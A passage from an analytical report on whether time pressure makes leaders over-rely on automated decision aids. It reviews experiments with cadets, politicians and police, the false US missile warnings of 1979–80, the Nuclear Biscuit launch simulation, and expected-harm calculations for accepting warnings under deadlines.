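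The Register quotes a description of the troops as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". The Ministry of Defence summary states that they were fully trained, but adds that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. Their compliance therefore came partly from their training. As with pilots who obey collision-avoidance commands, it is hard to tell how much came from the pressure of the moment.

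The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. Waiting was therefore the check most likely to save the aircraft, but it seemed the most dangerous one to the crew, who believed that a missile was heading for their radar.

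## Comparing laboratory volunteers with professionals and politicians

Most people in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and even the professionals were specialists judging the kind of case they handle at work. Heads of government might rely on aids more or less than these participants do, whatever the deadline, and a deadline might also change their reliance by a different amount. One difference doesn't imply the other, since a group could rely on an aid half as much as students do and still respond to a deadline as students do. Most comparisons between groups cover only how much each group relies on aids overall, because few researchers have given both groups more than one time limit.

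### Skill at the task and knowledge of AI

Experienced people usually give an aid less weight, as the most senior pathologists and radiologists did in the medical experiments. Their own answers are better, so they have less reason to defer to it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured skill at a task and knowledge of AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

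People who had misidentified all five practice aircraft changed their answers after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for people who had identified all five correctly. The AI's advice was right half the time, so it contradicted both groups equally often. The skilled group was therefore less willing to defer, changing their answers in roughly 36% of disagreements, compared with at least 50% for the unskilled group.

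Knowledge of AI had a less regular effect. In a statistical model, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. By this account, a leader who has had a few briefings on AI might defer more than one who has had none.

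The fall at the upper end is less certain than the rise, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions about AI correctly and few scored near the top of the scale. A higher switch rate also doesn't necessarily mean over-reliance, since half of the advice was correct.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of a deadline. Participants had 10 seconds to identify each aircraft before any advice appeared in the easier rounds, and 7 seconds in the harder ones. The harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, and everyone did them last. After AI advice, participants switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which could be due to the time limit, the images or fatigue.

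Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public partly by pointing out that relatively junior military personnel, not "elites working in the White House", would identify aircraft. This defence is fair, but it also limits what we can infer from the results about a president.

### Managers' accounts of hurried decisions

A leader may have little skill at any particular technical task but long practice at deciding in a hurry. Maule and Summers's study of professionals is the closest evidence on that kind of experience. Of the 220 people recruited, 209 described a usable example of a hurried decision, such as whether to hire someone, how much to bid for a contract or whether to sue. These participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they had used each of 37 ways of coping.

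The ratings fell into six groups. Managers said they had mostly worked longer hours (an average of 3.2) and concentrated on the most important information (3.1). Relying on intuition came next (3.0), followed by working faster and involving other people (2.7 each). Managers were least likely to say they had challenged or ignored the deadline (1.8).

Students in a laboratory usually cannot stay late or hand part of the job to a colleague, so experiments leave out some of the ways experienced people cope. The managers who filtered information more also tended to work faster, whereas earlier laboratory research had found that people who did more of one did less of the other. But managers who gave a high rating to any one of the six strategies tended to rate the others highly too, which might only mean that some people gave high ratings to everything, or that some deadlines were tighter than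 others.

Involving other people is the strategy most like consulting a decision aid, since it includes asking for advice as well as delegating. It is also one of the two strategies with the weakest statistical support. Maule and Summers compared their results with random data, and the comparison clearly supported the other four. They kept the two weaker ones partly because both made intuitive sense.

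The study had no decision aid and did not vary the time available. It suggests that experienced people have more ways to cope with a deadline, but not that they are better at checking advice. Managers who relied on intuition also tended to accept that doing so would make their decision worse, so they did not regard intuition as a full substitute for more time.

### Decision biases in elected politicians

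In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested whether serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel make better decisions than the people who volunteer for experiments.

In one task, Sheffer and colleagues asked politicians and other people whether to extend a small loan programme. This tested for the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with a project because of money they have already spent and cannot recover. Politicians showed a stronger tendency than other people to stay with a failing commitment. They were also more attached to a policy when the researchers presented it as the status quo.

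Politicians' choices also depended heavily on whether the researchers described the same outcomes as gains or losses. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* reports that this framing effect was larger among Canadian members of parliament than among 515 Canadian citizens.

These results count against the idea that political experience protects leaders from ordinary errors of judgment. They don't show that politicians over-rely on machines, because none of the tasks included automated advice. Politicians' stronger attachment to the status quo could increase or reduce their reliance on an aid. They may be slow to abandon a recommendation that arrives first and becomes the default plan, but also slow to accept a warning against a course of action they have already committed to.

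The researchers did not compare deadlines either, and a deadline might not make these biases worse. Maule and Summers cite a 1993 experiment in which time pressure reduced the effect of framing. Whether it would do so for politicians is unknown.

In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, Curtis Bram found that all three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. That willingness depends more on values than on skill, so the finding is weaker evidence of how a leader would handle a recommendation.

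### Elites and the public across many experiments

In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected studies that had run the same experiment on political elites and on ordinary people. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared how much each experimental change, such as a new detail in a scenario, affected each group's responses.

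Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, reanalysed Kertzer's collection of 162 comparisons between elites and the public from 26 studies. The two groups responded significantly differently in 39 of the comparisons (24%), and in 19 (12%) after Kertzer corrected for the number of tests. He concluded that elites and the public usually respond alike.

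If elites and the public usually respond alike to a change in a scenario, it is reasonable to start by assuming that a shorter deadline would also affect them alike.

However, two groups will also appear alike if the experimental change affects neither of them. After excluding unsuitable comparisons and combining similar ones, Guntermann and Lenz were left with 90 changes, of which only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. The groups differed significantly in 12 of the 28 cases where the public responded (43%) and in 19 of the 30 where elites did (63%). When neither group responded, they differed in only 7% of cases.

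The 63% figure probably overstates the difference. Many of the elite samples were small, and an effect in a small sample usually has to look large to be statistically significant. Some of the effects selected for being significant therefore look large by luck, and these will tend to differ from the public's response. The 43% figure should be less affected if the public samples were larger, but it is based on only 28 cases.

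Small samples also make real differences easy to miss. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average study in political science has only an 11% chance of detecting the effect it tests for. When such a study finds no significant difference between groups, that is weak evidence that the groups are the same.

Some of the clearest differences between elites and the public concern subjects close to that of this report. Guntermann and Lenz point to a 2006 study by Alex Mintz and colleagues, who concluded that the two groups made very different decisions about the same foreign-policy situation. The collection also includes an experiment on lobbying in which experienced parliamentarians did worse than students, so the differences do not always favor elites.

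Elites and the public were more alike in the control conditions, where the researchers changed nothing, and their average decisions and attitudes had a correlation of 0.87. Kertzer had separately compared the foreign-policy opinions of 5,741 elites and 20,479 members of the American public. After he adjusted for demographic differences, the correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 across the years he studied. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many of the gaps in attitudes to differences in the makeup of the two groups, not to the elites' expertise. Peez gives education, age and income as examples of such differences.

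If Kertzer is right, older and highly educated volunteers should be a better substitute for leaders than undergraduates are, at least on questions of opinion. The argument is weaker for decision aids, because checking an aid takes knowledge of the subject. Two groups can share opinions about foreign policy even if one is much better at reading a radar display.

### Officials and cadets with automated advice

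*'Just like I thought' (2023)* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

The researchers conclude that police officers do not follow AI blindly, and that their discretion could correct faulty recommendations. But an officer who follows advice that matches what they already thought may not be relying on it. Officers who accept only such advice also lose most of the benefit of a good aid, which is to correct them when they would have been wrong. The experiment varied whether the advice fitted the officers' judgment and whether it came with an explanation, but not how much time they had.

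Following advice selectively is therefore different from checking it selectively, and it can be harmful when people select on the wrong basis. In an experiment on evaluating teachers, participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

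Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point provide a more direct comparison with the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets the aircraft task that Horowitz and Kahn had used. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one in an estimated 8.3% of decisions, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for differences such as age, sex and performance in the practice rounds. The gap in willingness to defer is probably wider than this, because the cadets had more right answers to change. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about the rate expected from guessing. If both groups were as accurate in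 the easier rounds as in practice, cadets abandoned about 11% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public about 35%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, but this comparison is doubtful. They say the analysis covers trials on which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, yet their figure for the public comes from 1,592 trials. The 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions included AI advice, so they would have received it only about 1,560 times in total. The count therefore seems to include trials on which the person and the AI agreed. If so, someone who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept their answer would count as having rejected its advice. Cadets were right more often, so the similar percentages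 could conceal a difference in how the two groups treated correct advice.

The cadets also responded more to how the adviser was described. They switched almost twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested as when they described it as still undergoing tests, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. The advice in this experiment was right or wrong at random under either description, so the description did not indicate accuracy. Outside the laboratory, though, it is sensible to give more weight to a well-tested system.

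Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets all attended one American academy and took part in 2025, whereas the public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022. The cadets also understood the task much better than the public did, and a statistical adjustment based on five practice aircraft may not remove that advantage. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

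As in the original version, the researchers changed the time limit only when they also changed the difficulty of the images. The cadets may have been harder to mislead in general, but the experiment does not show whether a shorter deadline would have affected them less than it affected the public.

### The missing experiment with leaders

Neither these studies nor the experiments on pilots, doctors or military tasks tested political leaders using automated advice under deadlines that the researchers varied. The studies whose participants were most like leaders provide the least evidence about automated aids and deadlines.

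| People tested | Did they receive automated advice? | Did researchers vary the time separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel | No | No |
| Managers and other professionals | No | No |
| Dutch police officers | Yes | No |
| West Point cadets | Yes | No |
| Pathologists | Yes | Yes |
| Belgian military cadets and officers | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows come from experiments by Rosbach and colleagues and Salatino and colleagues. In both, small groups of people judged cases within their own profession or training. Heads of government would more often receive advice on subjects that other people understand better than they do.

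Leaders may resist wrong advice because they are used to advisers who disagree, and they need no technical knowledge to ask what the evidence is or who thinks otherwise. They may also be more confident, and participants in the face-matching experiment switched to the aid's answer less often when they felt sure of their own. But confidence makes people harder to persuade in general, so unless it reflects real skill, it leads them to reject good advice as well as bad. The pilots who diagnosed faults under time pressure were no more accurate when they felt confident.

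Lack of expertise may matter more. Suppose an aid is right 85% of the time and a deadline leaves a minute to check its advice. Suppose also that in that minute a specialist would catch 60% of the aid's errors and overturn 5% of its correct recommendations, while a leader looking at the same evidence would catch 30% of the errors and overturn 15% of the correct recommendations. By the checking formula, the specialist would raise accuracy from 85% to about 90%, but the leader would lower it to about 77% and would do better to accept the advice unchecked.

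These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a leader's rank could matter less than whether a specialist can check the advice first. A leader who asks the specialist benefits from a better check without needing to understand the display, but finding the specialist, explaining the question and waiting for an answer all take time. A deadline could therefore make a leader more dependent on an aid by leaving too little time to consult the people who would have questioned it, even if the leader's trust in machines stayed the same.

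## Comparing laboratory tasks with a head of government's crisis

A leader's crisis differs from a laboratory task in at least seven ways that could change how much people rely on an aid. Some should raise reliance, and others should lower it.

| In the laboratory | In a leader's crisis | Most likely effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to decide | Minutes, days or weeks | Lower with days or weeks, unclear with minutes |
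| Hundreds of cases | One event | Unclear |
| Reliability that people know or can learn | Unknown reliability | Depends on the aid's reputation |
| A right answer | Often a contested answer | Unclear for the recommendation, higher for the list of options |
| Working alone | Working through staff | Higher, because staff have already removed many errors |
| Small payments | Grave and unequal losses | Lower for irreversible steps, higher for precautions |
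| A one-word cue | An argued recommendation | Higher |

### How officers handled false missile warnings

American officers had only minutes to judge several false warnings of a Soviet missile attack in 1979 and 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes the system the officers used. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radars then tracked the missile. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts, including one in the Pentagon and one belonging to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. The satellites and some of the radars also sent data directly to all four posts, so officers could compare the conclusion of NORAD's computer with evidence that had not passed through it.

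On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a massive attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the event to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed inconsistencies. One was that the display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, while radars that were working normally had detected none. Staff judged the warning false in less than six minutes. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off during the alert, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board.

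On 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, many more. SAC staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The cause was a faulty chip that replaced some zeros in a routine message with twos. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

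These officers questioned the warnings and, unlike the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, could check them against separate sensor data. They also knew what a real attack should look like, so random numbers made them suspicious.

But the record consists entirely of false alarms, so it can't show whether the same officers would have accepted a correct warning. An officer who dismissed every warning would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater asked whether staff could have dealt with a real attack if erroneous data had come first. The alarms also came when there was no acute confrontation. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that officials might have been jumpier, and might have launched bombers or worse, during serious tension with Moscow.

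### Precautions and irreversible steps

The officers treated precautions differently from irreversible steps. At the time, SAC required the duty officer to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, so starting the engines followed the rule. The rule made some sense, because starting the engines unnecessarily did little harm, while starting them late could have meant losing the aircraft. After the June alarms, SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data first, under most conditions.

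Laboratory participants can usually only accept or reject a recommendation, whereas a leader or an officer can act on part of it and keep checking. How much reliance there was in June 1980 therefore depends on what is counted. There was a great deal if the engine starts count as reliance, but none if only irreversible actions do.

High stakes should make people check more before an irreversible step, but the military experiments described earlier gave mixed results. The sums of money in those experiments were small, and no payment to volunteers could imitate the losses in a war. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist who studies nuclear decisions, instead expects people to take more mental shortcuts when the stakes are high.

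### What reaches the president

None of these warnings reached the president through the formal procedure. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. Only four warnings led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. A missile attack conference, which brings in the president, had never taken place.

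The four cases included a real launch in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that one of them might have been heading for an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected a launch, but it was not an attack. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter of seven false alarms since 1960. In every case, NORAD's commander had reported no confidence that an attack was under way.

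Such filtering changes how much a leader should rely on a warning. Suppose one warning in 1,000 is real, and staff pass on every real warning but only one in 100 of the false ones. Then about 9% of the warnings the leader sees are real, compared with 0.1% of those the staff see. The leader has much better reason to believe a warning than the staff had, although most that reach the leader are still false. Staff can also add errors of their own, as the crew of the Vincennes did, or use up time the leader needs.

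The closest a false warning is known to have come to reaching President Carter was a phone call to his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Robert Gates recounted Brzezinski's version in a 1996 memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. He told Odom to make sure the Strategic Air Command was launching its planes, and said he would wait for a second call to confirm the launch and the targets. In that call, Odom reported 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

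By this account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he waited for confirmation and ordered a precaution in the meantime. Like the officers, he neither fully accepted nor fully rejected the warning.

The story is second-hand, and historians disagree about its date. The National Security Archive places the call on 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980. The hour of the call fits June better, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, while PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the start of the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. But Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November. If the account merges two events, it is poor evidence of what Brzezinski thought minute by minute.

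### Minutes, days and a single event

The warning times were far longer than the few seconds that luggage screeners had. The National Security Archive says satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack, although missiles from nearby submarines could leave much less. Minutes can still create intense time pressure. After Odom received another false alarm at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, about a missile off the coast of Oregon, he told Brzezinski that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

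The ratings collected by Ordóñez and colleagues suggest that what matters is the time available relative to the time needed. The officers in November 1979 needed less than six minutes because the decisive evidence was already on another screen. A leader trying to tell whether a neighbour's troop movements are an exercise or an invasion may need weeks. Fifteen minutes could therefore be long enough to check one recommendation thoroughly but too short to check another properly.

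Many crises last much longer than a missile's flight. The political scientist Michael Brecher defined an international crisis partly by a finite, but not necessarily short, time for response, so his definition can include crises that last weeks or months. Extra days should reduce reliance on an aid, since a leader has time to consult people who disagree with it. But leaders may not feel that they have more choice. Ole Holsti, who analysed diplomatic documents from the weeks before the First World War, found that as stress rose, leaders saw their own options narrowing but thought their opponents still had room to choose. A leader who sees only one option left might welcome an aid that endorses it. This is speculative, because the leaders of 1914 had no such aid, and their options may really have been narrowing.

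Laboratory participants usually judge dozens or hundreds of cases, which affects reliance in two opposite ways. A long run of good advice can make people stop checking, and a leader who faces a single event has had no such run. But practice also helps people find a method that suits the deadline, as it did for students choosing among gambles in Payne and colleagues' experiment. Leaders have had little practice. According to Just Security, most presidents since Truman took office without direct experience of managing nuclear risk. The researchers behind the Nuclear Biscuit simulation found no evidence that any president except Carter had taken part in realistic drills for a launch decision.

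Like the laboratory participants, the warning staff handled many similar cases. They held 3,703 routine conferences in the same 18 months, besides the 147 about possible threats. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". The staff knew the warnings well enough to spot a false one quickly, but they could also have learned from so many harmless warnings to expect the next one to be harmless.

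Participants in many experiments also learn how reliable the aid is, from the instructions or from experience. A leader can't learn this from the warning record. None of the 147 possible threats was an attack, so if they were typical, the true share of attacks among such warnings is probably below about 2% (at 95% confidence). For the four warnings that went further, the same calculation shows only that the share is probably below 53%. There are no cases to count for warnings that reach the president. A leader therefore has to rely on what other people say about the system, and the results for the West Point cadets suggest that what they say could matter a great deal.

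### A leader woken at night

Several of the calls came in the early hours, when the people receiving them were likely to be tired. Researchers in Berlin used the simulated life-support system described earlier to test how tiredness affects the use of an automated aid. Thirty-two engineering students worked with an aid that diagnosed faults, once during the day and once between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. For half of the students, the aid also offered to carry out the repair.

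The students checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly at night than by day, although the researchers had thought that tired people might save effort by trusting the aid. They spent 22.7 seconds verifying a diagnosis at night and 19.6 by day, and opened 97% of the readings they needed at night and 92% by day. Towards the end of the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who encountered it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who encountered it at night.

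The students apparently sensed that they were more likely to make mistakes and took more care, but as a result they reacted more slowly in a secondary task. Among those tested by day, the seven who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened on average 61.5% of the readings that would have shown it was wrong, while the other nine had opened all of them. This supports the view that missed checks cause most such errors.

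The experiment weakens the assumption that a tired leader will accept advice uncritically. However, each student saw only one wrong diagnosis and had no strict deadline, only a counter showing how long each fault had lasted. The researchers suggested that people may take this extra care only when their workload is fairly light. The students had stayed awake, whereas Brzezinski had been asleep, and people can be groggy for some minutes after waking. A short deadline would fall within those minutes and leave less time for extra checks.

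### A launch decision in virtual reality

The Nuclear Biscuit is a virtual-reality simulation that puts volunteers in the president's place for about 15 minutes. Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, designed it and named it after the card that carries the president's launch codes. In *15 minutes to save the world*, Borger (2021) described playing it. A siren sounds in the Oval Office, and a military aide leads the president to an underground situation room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, thought with high confidence to be heading for the United States, and that the attack would kill an estimated two million Americans. A general warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles unless the president decides before a clock reaches zero.

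The aide then lays out three strike options. The smallest would kill 5 to 15 million Russians, the next 10 to 25 million, and the largest 30 to 45 million. Participants can question their advisers, but the answers leave much uncertain. When Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning, his aides said it was impossible to know for sure.

Between September and December 2021, Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which supported the project. In the abstract for their seminar at the program, they describe one experiment and two controlled observations, and conclude that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally. Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that the great majority of participants so far had chosen one of the three strikes.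 In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an introduction to an interview with Weiner, Riles writes that two-thirds of participants launched, even when they had heard that the alarm might be false. Kütt and Riles may be describing different groups of participants.

A high launch rate does not show how much participants relied on the warning. Some may have believed that retaliation was right if the attack was real, and that it probably was. Others may have launched without deciding whether to believe the warning. Weiner said that people felt they were deciding under uncertainty and wished they knew more, and that some probably picked an option just to end the experience. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what participants asked and believed before they chose. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), a data deposit, includes transcripts of participants' actions and interviews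 that could help.

The reported results also don't show how time pressure affected the participants, because they include no comparison with people who had longer. Participants given an hour with the same sirens, advisers and options might have launched as often. The participants, especially those from Washington, were probably more like real advisers than most laboratory volunteers are, but they knew that nobody would die.

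Borger rejected all three options. He ordered a strike to be launched only if missiles landed and his staff confirmed that the attack was real, and he delegated the authority to the vice president in case he was dead by then. Only waiting was certain to show whether the warning was true, as it might have been for the Patriot crew. It was also the choice he was under the most pressure to reject, both from the general and from the lack of time.

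### Advice in the form of a menu

The options an aid or adviser presents can influence a leader even without a recommendation. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which Weiner gave some people only a set of nuclear strikes to choose from and told others explicitly that they could choose not to launch. More people declined to launch when they saw that option, including some who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. People in the first group could also have refused, but apparently many did not think of it. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, add that most people chose some form of retaliation when the list did not include the option not to launch, even if they felt deeply uneasy about it.

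Adding a worse option can have a similar effect. Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save American troops. Some people refused to strike when they had only two choices. When they could choose between not striking, a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill two million, some of them chose the smaller strike because it looked better next to the larger one.

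The usual measures of reliance would miss this influence. A president who overrules a general's preferred strike and picks the mildest one has rejected the recommendation but still accepted the list of options. These experiments concern contested choices, which have no agreed correct answer. Sensors can help establish whether missiles are in the air, but further readings cannot show that a proposed response is wrong. A leader can therefore check the warning thoroughly and still depend heavily on whoever wrote the list.

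The surveys did not compare different deadlines. People who filter out information when hurried might look beyond the list less often, but this is still a prediction.

### Arguments from language models

Most aids in the experiments give a verdict in a word or a colour. A language model can give a leader several paragraphs of reasons and answer questions about them. The leader then has more to check, but the reasons take time to read, and a fluent argument can make a wrong recommendation look well founded. The closest evidence suggests that such explanations would increase reliance. Seeing more of an aid's reasoning mainly made Tatasciore and colleagues' participants more willing to agree with it, and flawed advice from ChatGPT misled the physicians in Pakistan even without a tight deadline.

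There is less evidence from outside medicine. The *Offloading Score* experiment gave programmers different deadlines, but only to test a new measure of reliance. In a King's College simulation of war, mentioned in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a language model itself makes the decisions about nuclear weapons. Such a study can show what a model would choose, but not whether a hurried person would follow its advice. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, a workshop report for the European Leadership Network, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) describe the effect of new technologies on nuclear decisions as neglected.

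AI Frontiers argues that governments will not hand launch decisions to machines, but that the speed of machines may make people more likely to choose war. If so, an aid could create the time pressure under which a leader has to judge its advice. In the experiments described earlier, the deadline and the aid are separate, so the results provide little evidence about this possibility.

Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He was describing everyday work, not a crisis. If a leader forms a view before consulting a chatbot, the situation resembles an advice-second experiment, and a deadline may lead the leader to keep that view. If the leader consults the chatbot first, the situation is closer to an advice-first experiment.

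### Applying one laboratory result to a missile warning

In the alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, timers raised acceptance of bad advice from 41% to 59% when the advice came first. A warning that wakes a leader also comes first. If a deadline raised the leader's acceptance of bad advice by the same 18 percentage points, whether this did harm would depend on three unknown quantities.

One is r, the share of such recommendations that are correct. Another is the ratio of A, the harm of accepting a wrong recommendation, to B, the harm of rejecting a correct one. The last is d, the amount by which the deadline reduces the rejection of correct advice, since people who accept more bad advice may accept more good advice too. By the same accounting as in the checking formula:

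change in expected harm = 0.18 × (1 − r) × A − d × r × B

The deadline does more harm than good when A/B is greater than (d / 0.18) × r / (1 − r). The table gives this break-even ratio for two values of d. The first applies if the deadline mainly increases the acceptance of bad advice, and the second if it increases the acceptance of all advice equally.

| Share of recommendations that are correct (r) | Break-even A/B if d is 5 points | Break-even A/B if d is 18 points |
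|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 27.5 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 278 | 999 |

Suppose an aid reports an attack, and accepting the report means launching at once. Suppose also that launching at a country that has not attacked is 100 times as bad as failing to launch in time, so A/B is 100. The extra acceptance then does harm in both columns if 99% or fewer of such reports are correct. The 9% in the example about staff is within that range, and so is any figure the warning record could support. The extra acceptance would do good only if the reports were almost never wrong, as in the last row.

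If the aid instead reports that there is no attack, the two harms swap. Accepting a wrong all-clear means failing to launch in time, and rejecting a correct one means launching for nothing, so A/B is 1/100. The extra acceptance now helps in every row. With these losses, accepting the aid's report more often under time pressure is dangerous when it reports an attack and useful when it reports none, and this holds across a wide range of reliabilities.

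Time pressure does not always make a leader's decisions worse. If the two mistakes are equally bad, its effect depends on r, and the deadline improves decisions when 90% of recommendations are correct. The choice of 100 is also debatable. Someone who thought that losing the land-based missiles was a tenth as bad as a mistaken launch would use 10, and would reach the opposite conclusion for an attack report that was right 99% of the time.

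The exact size of the laboratory effect matters less than these unknowns. If the true increase were 9 points, the break-even ratios would double, whereas raising r from 90% to 99% would multiply them by 11. The direction of the effect matters more than its size. When people had less time to revise an answer, they often kept the view they already held. If a deadline affects leaders in the same way, a leader who doubted that an attack was coming would be less likely to accept a warning, whether it was true or false.
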